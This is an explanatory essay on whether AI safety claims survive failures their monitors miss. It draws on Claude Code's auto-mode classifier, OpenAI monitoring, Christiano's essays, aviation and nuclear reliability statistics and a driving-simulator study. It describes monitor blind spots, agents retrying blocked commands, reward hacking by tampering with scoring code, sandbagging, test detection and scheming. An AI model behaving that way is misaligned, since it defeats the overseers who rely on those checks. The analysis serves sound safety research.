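# Whether a safety property can tolerate failures that its monitor misses

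## The question, the terms and the basic arithmetic

AI developers rely on monitors to find unsafe behaviour in their systems. A monitor may be a test suite, a classifier, a second AI model or a person who reads logs, and each of these misses some unsafe behaviour. A safety claim about a monitored system therefore has to allow for failures that the monitor misses. Only some claims can remain true despite such failures, and whether a claim can may change once the developer starts to train the system on the monitor's verdicts.

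Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is an example. It runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. In its original default setting, it asks for permission first, and users accept 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead. The classifier is a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then allows or blocks the command. It has to stop actions like those in Anthropic's log of past incidents, in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another attempted changes to a production database.

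A *safety property* is a statement about what a system must not do, or may do only rarely. One example is that Claude Code runs no destructive command without the user's authorisation. The *monitor* is whatever judges whether a behaviour is a failure, in this case the classifier. *Coverage* is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. A *miss* is a failure that the monitor passes, and a *false alarm* is acceptable behaviour that it flags. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The classifier raised false alarms on 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases, so its coverage on those cases was 83%. Monitoring papers call coverage "recall" or "true positive rate" and a miss a "false negative", while papers on automated grading call a miss a "false positive", because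 the grader passed bad work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not asked for a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but the request looks enough like approval for the classifier to accept it. A failure that looks acceptable to the monitor is a *disguised failure*. The disguise was accidental in these cases, but it can also arise because training selected for behaviour that passes the monitor, or because the system intends to get past it.

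A monitor's coverage depends on which failures it faces. The same classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands from a controlled study, and that its miss rate on attacks by outside testers fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the rate on real traffic. The 52 real cases come closest to ordinary use, but the sample is so small that its nine misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only cases that somebody noticed.

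### From coverage to the failures that remain

Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and one action in 10,000 is a failure. That makes 100 failures a day. A monitor with 95% coverage flags 95 of them and misses 5, or about 1,825 a year. If the developer blocks everything the monitor flags, the rate of failures left over is the *residual failure rate*:

residual failure rate = failure rate × (1 − coverage) = 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005

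or five per million actions. The developer can halve this number by making the agent fail half as often, or by raising coverage from 95% to 97.5%. The *acceptable failure rate* is the highest residual failure rate at which the safety property still counts as met. Aviation and nuclear engineers derive such a number from the harm they are prepared to accept. AI companies seldom do. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that their safety frameworks speak of reducing risk to "an acceptable level" and leave the level undefined.

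We need a value for coverage to use the formula, and we can't calculate it from the number of alarms alone. A monitor that raises 95 genuine alarms a day could be catching 95% of 100 failures or 50% of 190.

| Coverage | Failures per day | Flagged per day | Missed per day | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 1,825 |
| 50% | 190 | 95 | 95 | 34,675 |
| 10% | 950 | 95 | 855 | 312,075 |

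A developer who sees only the flags cannot tell which row applies. A drop in flags is just as ambiguous. If they fall from 95 to 10 after a round of training, the agent may be failing about a tenth as often, or it may be failing as often as before while the monitor catches only one failure in ten. Even counting the 95 is laborious, because at Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a million actions a day produce about 4,000 false alarms, and someone has to separate the genuine failures from them.

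OpenAI has published monitoring figures for its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that in five months the company's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on a task). About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered moderate alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. Such numbers could come from well-behaved agents or from a monitor that misses many failures. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by a researcher at OpenAI, gives 99.9% as the share of internal coding traffic that the company monitors, but this figure sets no lower limit on the share of failures the monitor catches. The company also noted that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own. One commenter on the post called this a low bar, since it does not test the monitor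 against behaviour designed to evade it. Developers can plant known failures and count how many the monitor finds, though the result holds only for failures like the ones they planted.

### What a single miss costs

Five missed failures a day can be minor or disastrous, depending on what the safety property forbids. Anthropic grades the severity of its agents' actions from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company such as a leak of all its source code. At the bottom of that scale, harms are small and add up, so a safety property only has to specify an average failure rate.

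Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend), worked out this case in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the average over periods much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system. The system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

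His formal version uses three quantities: ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the number of decisions made before the developer can retrain on new data, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for total loss, relative to a perfectly aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss allowed per decision shrinks over time. If ρ and k are both 1, and ignoring constants, that average is 0.01 after 10,000 decisions and 0.001 after a million. The standard training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, satisfies a bound of this form when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that something similar should hold for them.

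The argument also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that training has access to the true value of every action. A monitor that misses failures breaks this assumption. Retraining corrects the failures the monitor flags and leaves the missed ones alone, or even rewards them. Low stakes limit the harm from each missed failure, but they give no reason to expect missed failures to disappear. Christiano grants that a low-stakes world could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

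How long an error lasts depends on when the system gets feedback on it. Christiano notes in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016) that learning theory can often limit the total number of mistakes a system makes but gives little information about when they occur. He concludes that designers should build systems that survive a small number of errors at the worst possible moments. He also points out that one error can involve many bad decisions. If reviewers check a random 1% of decisions, a system that needs one correction will make about 100 bad decisions before the correction arrives, and one that needs ten will make about 1,000. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they look at. If they recognise only half, the 100 becomes 200, and if they never recognise a certain type of failure, the bad decisions continue.

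In the essay's example, an AI has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the trainer splits the range in half and compares the answers for the two halves. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the process until a single number is left, which a person can verify. If the AI's only mistake is about whether 1 is prime, its overall answer is wrong, but each check has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching that mistake.

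Other safety properties cannot tolerate even one failure. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls this the high-stakes regime, where avoiding the worst case matters more than good average performance. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler argued that the most thorough forms of oversight are probably too costly to apply to every decision in deployment. The system itself then has to be right every time, or almost every time.

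Here the residual failure rate must be far below one divided by the number of opportunities. A million actions a day is 365 million a year. At a residual rate of one in 365 million, the expected number of failures is one a year, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the rate has to fall to about 2.8 in 100 billion. The agent in the earlier example has five residual failures per million actions, which is about 180,000 times that rate. If all its failures were catastrophic and the developer could improve only the monitor, coverage would have to reach 99.99997%. Anthropic does not offer auto mode for such purposes, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They would have to review much more carefully than the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's study, who blocked the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

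Christiano proposes searching for catastrophes before deployment. An adversary, itself a trained model, constructs situations meant to provoke a catastrophe. An oracle judges the outcome, and the developer trains the system on every catastrophe found. The oracle is a monitor assumed to have perfect coverage. Christiano notes that a human could not fill this role for a powerful system, whose catastrophic actions might look inoffensive. An imperfect oracle would also mislead the search, because the adversary receives a reward when the oracle confirms a catastrophe and a penalty when it does not. Each miss would therefore train the adversary to avoid disguised failures.

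Other properties concern a lasting disposition of the system. The usual example is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while it appears to cooperate. One confirmed act of scheming refutes the claim that a model does not scheme, however many harmless actions surround it. A low frequency of such acts is not reassuring either, because a scheming system has reason to wait until the act is likely to succeed. In 2016, Christiano described how this could arise. A model may perform well in training because doing so lets it survive selection, then behave differently once its survival no longer depends on good performance. He called the scenario outlandish and argued that continued selection during deployment would limit the damage, as long as the application could withstand a few such episodes. High-stakes applications do not meet that condition.

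Confirming such an act is harder than confirming that an agent deleted a database. *Misalignment classifiers*, another Alignment Forum post, points out that intentional misalignment is a property of the relation between a trajectory and an agent, not of the trajectory alone. Two agents may fail a test of dangerous capabilities with identical answers, one for lack of skill and the other on purpose (which researchers call sandbagging). A monitor that reads only the record could see every step and still miss the sandbagging.

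### Where the monitor's verdict goes

The effect of a miss also depends on how the developer uses the verdict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three uses at the company. Monitors alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Reward models, which score behaviour during training, discourage unsafe actions. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations.

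When a monitor stops actions, as in Claude Code, a miss lets one bad action through but does not change the model. Repeated attempts still raise the risk, because Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent, which then looks for another approach. The system calls in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, an agent that made three attempts at a forbidden action would succeed about 43% of the time.

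When developers use a monitor to decide whether to accept a finished model, a miss can lead them to release a bad model to all its users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations and monitoring.

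A monitor that supplies the training signal has a more lasting influence because its misses shape the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical parameters) to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A monitor whose verdict sets the reward is called a *grader*, or often a "verifier" in papers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety document for the model of that name, describes how reasoning models learn this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

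A model can find strategies that raise the reward without accomplishing the task. This is called *reward hacking*, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems. *Misalignment classifiers* cites agents, observed by the evaluation group METR, that tampered with the Python functions that scored them instead of improving their solutions.

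The cause of a grader's misses determines how much they encourage such behaviour. A *random miss* does not depend on any feature of the behaviour. If a grader passes all acceptable work and a random 5% of failures, acceptable work earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0.05 on average, so training still favours acceptable work. A *learnable miss* depends on a feature that the model can learn to produce, such as a confident note that all tests passed. If the grader passes any work with this note, a failure that includes it always earns 1. Coverage may be 95% when training begins, because few failures include the note, and fall towards zero as the model learns to add it.

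*Training against a monitor* means changing a model's weights so that the monitor flags it less often. Fewer flags afterwards may mean that the model behaves better or that it hides bad behaviour better. Developers can therefore keep a *held-out monitor*, which they use only to evaluate the result. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment.

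Many developers also restrain the training itself with a *KL penalty*, a term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

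where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model rarely produces a certain disguised failure, a large β makes it costly for the trained model to produce that failure often. It makes useful new behaviour costly too, because the penalty depends only on how far the outputs have moved.

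## Aircraft and reactor protection: setting a failure rate and showing that it is met

The software that flies an airliner or shuts down a nuclear reactor does not learn from the devices that monitor it, so its safety is easier to calculate than that of an AI model in training. Engineers in both industries have decades of practice at this. They decide how much harm to accept, derive from that an acceptable failure rate for each system, and then look for evidence that the system meets the rate, which is much harder than deriving it.

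### From accepted harm to a failure rate

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that prevents safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that it never occurs in the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers shorten this to "not in the life of the fleet". Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how the phrase becomes a number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system has ten failure conditions that could be catastrophic. The budget for each condition is then

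1 ÷ (10⁷ flight hours × 100 failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

or one in a billion. This is slightly more generous than the phrase suggests. If all 100 conditions sat exactly at their limit, the fleet could expect one catastrophe in its lifetime and would have a 63% chance of at least one. The number keeps the promise only if most conditions stay well below it.

European regulators arrived at the same rate from accident statistics. According to their advisory text *AMJ 25.1309*, aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and about 10% of these were due to problems with aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse, so all the systems on an aircraft together may cause at most one serious accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers can't check that total until they have analysed every system,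 so they need a target for each part. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 potentially fatal failure conditions and divided 10⁻⁷ by 100, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

Both calculations assume a round figure of 100 failure conditions. With 1,000, the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰. The standard of acceptable risk differs between them, and in both it is a choice rather than a technical finding. One uses the past accident rate, and the other uses roughly one catastrophe per aircraft type.

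Besides setting a failure rate, regulators forbid designs in which any single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability requirement because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. The FAA asks for specific design features or reliability tests instead.

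A failure rate per hour suits a system that continuously controls something dangerous. A reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong in the reactor, so an hourly rate would be a poor measure of its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, recommend using the *probability of failure on demand* for such systems, which is the chance that the system fails to act when the plant needs it. The accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by this probability. If a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year and the protection system fails on one demand in 10 million, a shutdown will fail on average once in 10 million years.

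This is the formula for the residual failure rate in different terms. Each demand is a failure of the plant, and the probability of failure on demand is one minus the coverage. A protection system that fails once in a thousand demands has a coverage of 99.9%, compared with 83% for Claude Code's classifier.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of errors, and the system was required to have a failure probability no worse than 10⁻³. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the requirement for the plant's protection as a whole as 10⁻⁷. The secondary system, which is much simpler, hard-wired and does not depend on software, therefore had to reduce the probability of failure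 by a further factor of 10,000. For a later reactor then proposed for the UK, the paper gives an overall requirement of 10⁻⁹.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose that a system goes through n independent trials and never fails. If its true failure probability is p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely the record becomes, and by convention statisticians reject any value of p that would make it less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

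p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim that the system fails less than 0.3% of the time. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs more trials to support the same claim. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour at the same confidence requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running.

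Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the same point with a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They worked out how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years. Testing ten copies at once would take 114,000 years and testing 10,000 would take 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

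Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with the evidence. In their model, an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will survive another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds on another billion. A strong prior belief can shorten the test, but then the conclusion comes almost entirely from that belief. In their example, someone who wants even odds on a million hours but will test for only a thousand has to believe in the million hours more or less from the start.

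Debugging has diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones left behind are rare and slow to find. In test data from a command-and-control system, the total running time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and at the 130th it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program in which removing six bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 98% to below 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

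Repairing a fault also weakens the evidence gathered before the repair. Most statistical models of debugging assume that each fix works or that bad fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini reject this assumption for safety-critical software, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault can make the system. A tester can be as confident as before only if they are confident that the repair added no fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain that confidence except by running the repaired system for a long time.

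A good record with earlier products does not close the gap either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1/12 chance, or about 8%, of falling short. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity.

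Aviation regulators certify software largely by how its makers develop and check it. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby counts the verification objectives in DO-178B, the aviation industry's software guidelines. He lists 57 objectives for software that needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, 65 for 10⁻⁷ and 66 for 10⁻⁹. The last step makes the requirement a hundred times stricter but adds only one objective, and he asks what the amount of checking has to do with the failure rate at all. He notes that no aircraft had by then crashed because of software, and that there had perhaps been enough flying hours to support a rate below 10⁻⁹. But there had also been several incidents, so the true rate might be closer to 10⁻⁷. He does not claim to know which is right. Most of the evidence for either rate came from flights with passengers on board.

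Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for validating such low rates in systems with complex software. In their 2011 follow-up, they say the remaining options are to deploy the system with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a less strict requirement, at least for the system's first years. They consider the last option honest because it presents the decision as a political one about acceptable risk and does not overstate the technical evidence to justify it. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone is prepared to pay for.

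Testing has become cheaper since 1993, and some systems allow many more trials than others. Butler and Finelli calculated that a flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second in use would need over a million years of testing at that speed. A system that handles one input a day in use, but can be tested at ten a second, would need only 1.3 years. Like the slower system, AI agents allow many trials, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once in simulated environments. But Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once testers can run enough trials, the main doubts are about the test environment and whatever judges the results.

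### Two protection systems and the chance that one is perfect

If testing can show only that the primary system at Sizewell B fails on no more than one demand in a thousand (10⁻³), engineers could add a second system of the same quality. They could not, however, multiply the two rates and claim that both systems would fail together on only one demand in a million. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder than others. A demand that defeats one system is more likely to be a hard one, so it is more likely to defeat the other.

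A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that each system fails on 10% of the hard demands, and that neither ever fails on an easy one. Each system then fails on one demand in a thousand. On a hard demand, both fail 1% of the time, and hard demands are 1% of the total, so they fail together on one demand in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate from simple multiplication. In general,

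P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

where θA and θB are the chances that systems A and B fail on a given demand. The covariance is positive when both find the same demands hard. It is zero only if hard demands for one are no harder than average for the other.

Programs written by separate teams can still fail together more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and joint failures were frequent enough for the experimenters to reject independence with 99% confidence. When failures are very rare, a tester cannot measure this dependence directly. If single versions fail once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a test of 100 years will probably show no joint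 failure. The tester may then assume independence and claim that the system is several hundred times more reliable than it is.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way round this for a pair of systems in which one is very simple. They ask whether the simple system has any fault that could ever make it fail, rather than how often it fails, and they call it *perfect* if it has none. Perfection is believable but not certain for a system of a few simple parts that engineers have analysed exhaustively, so an assessor can give it a probability. One way to understand this probability is as the share of designs with no such fault among all those that the same process might have produced for the same task.

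Let pA be the probability that the complex system A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. The proof has four steps:

1. Protection fails on a demand only if A and B both fail on it. If B is perfect, this never happens.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
3. The probability that protection fails is then at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
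4. B's perfection is a fact about B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once pA and pB are known, A's failure on a particular demand carries no information about it. The joint probability is therefore pA × pB.

The fourth step would not be valid for two fallible systems. A's failure suggests that today's demand is a hard one, which bears on whether B will fail today but not on whether B contains a fault. The second step makes the fourth possible, but its assumption is very pessimistic, since a real system with one obscure fault would still work on most demands.

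Perfection here means that the system never violates the critical safety requirement. A mathematical proof that the program matches its specification is good evidence of perfection but cannot replace it in the argument, because the specification may be wrong.

#### Allowing for dependent beliefs

The proof treats pA and pB as known. In practice, assessors have only opinions about them, and an assessor's opinion of one may affect their opinion of the other. If A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and may then doubt B as well, because B's designers worked from the same requirements.

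Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the task, in which case pA and pB are both 0.001, or that they did not, in which case both are 0.1. The correct bound is the average of the two products, 0.000001 and 0.01, which is about 0.005. Multiplying the average of pA by the average of pB, each 0.0505, gives about 0.0026, roughly half the correct bound, because it ignores the link between the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB.

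Littlewood and Rushby propose that assessors collect all such worries in a separate term, C. This is the probability of a fault common to both systems, and they assume that any such fault makes protection fail with certainty. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates if no common fault exists. With 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C. If better evidence reduced PA and PB to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would remain at about 10⁻⁵. British assessors refuse on principle to accept much smaller values for common faults, and nuclear guidance in the UK recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit. There is reason for their caution. Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the report that preceded their paper, remark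 that incorrect requirements seem to be the main source of failure in many safety-critical systems.

Littlewood and the statistician Andrey Povyakalo later found a rule that does not need C. The assessor multiplies the bounds on pA and pB and adds the doubts about each. For example, an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that protection fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule holds however the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB are related, but 15% is a lot of doubt for a claim about one failure in 100 million demands.

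### Monitors in aircraft, and their false alarms

Reactors have a safe state, and the protection system only has to reach it. An aircraft in flight has to keep operating. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the argument to what they call a *monitored architecture*, in which a complex system does the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm if the system violates a safety requirement. Other systems then ignore its output and a backup takes over. An AI agent with a classifier that blocks its commands has a similar layout. The bounds are

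rate of missed failures ≤ M₁ + F × P₁

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + G × P₂

F is the failure rate of the working system, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause a false alarm, and G is the rate of false alarms if it has such a fault. M₁ and M₂ allow for parts that the system and the monitor share, such as sensors. To compare designs, engineers multiply the rate of each event by the loss the event would cause and add the results.

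A P₁ of one in a thousand already reduces missed failures about a thousandfold, as long as shared parts contribute little. The requirement for false alarms can be stricter, because the monitor introduces them and nothing else in the system reduces their number. If false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million, or one in a thousand if testing has also shown that G is small.

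Two incidents show how these monitors go wrong. The first was in February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was sending correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept the commands from getting through. A separate device was measuring the fuel level and could have warned the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer used its readings only if both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had better data. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

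In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers of a monitor had considered such rates physically implausible, so the monitor treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset.

The A300's monitor worked as specified, but its designers chose the wrong property to check. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a probability of perfection can cover only the monitor's detection of the chosen property. How well that property corresponds to the actual danger varies from case to case, so this correspondence has a reliability and cannot be perfect. For the A340, they would have monitored the distribution of fuel between the tanks, which would have gone wrong much earlier in the flight than the level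 in the engine tanks.

This limits what AI developers can borrow. Claude Code's classifier has already missed real failures, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and including it does not lower the bound. A fixed permission that denies an agent write access to a production database is simple enough that a developer could reasonably claim it is perfect. But it protects only one database, and the safety property that an agent runs no destructive command without authorisation covers far more than any such rule. For a classifier, the developer has to rely on measured coverage instead.

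### A budget for an AI agent

If the developer of the earlier agent, which takes 365 million actions a year, will accept one missed failure a year, the accepted rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per action. If the developer has proven that the monitor's coverage is 95%, the agent itself may fail twenty times as often, at a rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. The agent would then fail about twenty times a year, and the monitor would catch nineteen of those failures. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 55 million trials without a failure to show that the agent meets this rate. Without counting the monitor, the developer would need about 1.1 billion.

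The developer can use the same rule to prove the coverage, with known failures as the trials. The monitor has to catch every one.

| Proven coverage | Highest failure rate allowed for the agent | Clean trials needed | Duration at a million actions a day | Known failures to catch without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 billion | 3 years | None |
| 95% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 55 million | 55 days | 59 |
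| 99% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 million | 11 days | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 million | About a day | About 3,000 |

Catching 59 known failures reduces the number of trials the developer needs by more than a billion. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so adding the two 5% doubts leaves the developer 90% confident in the result. The agent must already fail very rarely, though. One that fails once in 10,000 actions, like the agent in the earlier calculation, would fail about 5,500 times in 55 million trials.

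Testing an aircraft for three billion hours is infeasible, but an AI company could run 55 million trials. However, the calculation assumes that the system is fixed, the trials are representative and the judge detects each failure when it occurs. These assumptions are already hard to meet for reactor software, and they may all be false for a model that its developer retrains or that can disguise its failures.

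Retraining produces a different system. It is a repair in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, but its effects are much less contained than those of correcting a line of code, since it can change the model's behaviour on any task. A developer who retrains every month and tests at a million actions a day never completes 55 million trials on any one version. The evidence for the monitor may also no longer apply, because the new version may fail in ways that the monitor catches less often.

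Trials are representative if each situation is as likely in testing as in use. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An AI model may also be able to tell a test from real use. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, failure-free trials reveal nothing about how it behaves otherwise, however many there are. Trials must also be independent. Fifty-five million trials that repeat a thousand scenarios provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

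The known failures must also be representative of the agent's real failures, because the relevant coverage is the chance that the monitor catches a failure *given that this agent has just committed it*. If planted failures are easier to catch than real ones, the calculated residual failure rate will be too low, for the same reason as with two fallible protection systems. The agent may fail on the same actions that its monitor is likely to misjudge.

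Then somebody has to recognise the failures in the trials. No team can read 55 million records, so another monitor will have to judge them. If that judge recognises a share c of the failures, a clean record limits only the failures it can see, and the bound on the true failure rate becomes

3 ÷ (n × c)

A judge that recognises half the failures doubles the bound. If it never recognises a certain type of failure, c is zero for that type and there is no bound. The developer gains least by using the same monitor in testing and in deployment, because the monitor would also have missed in the trials every failure that it misses in use. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 55 million trials would also produce about 220,000 false alarms, which someone has to rule out.

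A monitor that might be perfect avoids some of these problems. A perfect monitor has no misses for a model to learn, and the proof already assumes that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the system does, which is the worst a model could do by disguising its failures. But training against the monitor breaks the fourth step of the proof, which requires the system's failures to be unrelated to the monitor's flaws, because training can connect them.

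Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of being flawed. If it has no flaw, training against it leaves an agent that fails once in a million actions. If it has a flaw, the agent learns to exploit it and fails on 10% of its actions. Averaged over both possibilities, the agent's failure probability is about 0.1%. The product bound multiplies this by the 1% chance of a flaw, which puts missed failures at one in 100,000. The true probability of a missed failure is the 1% chance of a flaw times the 10% failure rate, or one in 1,000, a hundred times higher. If the developer keeps the monitor out of training, the fourth step holds again, unless the monitors used in training have the same flaw.

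## A simulated vehicle: how coverage changes when the driver is retrained

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found that as a simulated car's neural network learned to drive more safely, the monitor's coverage fell, meaning that it prevented a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Engineers could save a lot of testing by measuring coverage once and combining it with an estimate of how often each new version of the system fails. But the study showed that the residual failure rate calculated this way can be badly wrong, because coverage can change with each version.

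### Five drivers and one monitor

The researchers used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic. The driver, which they call the *controller*, was a single neural network trained by reinforcement learning to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor, which did not learn, estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and braked if the car came too close to them. It used lidar, a laser sensor that the controller did not have.

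The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Coverage was hard to measure because a monitor that brakes early changes the rest of the trip, so the hazard it should have caught may never arise. The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, and recorded every command. Then they replayed the same commands with the monitor switched on. It could raise alerts at any time but brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They defined coverage as the number of crashes the monitor prevented, divided by the number the controller caused without the monitor. By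 this measure, a monitor that detects an obstacle but brakes too late has missed the failure.

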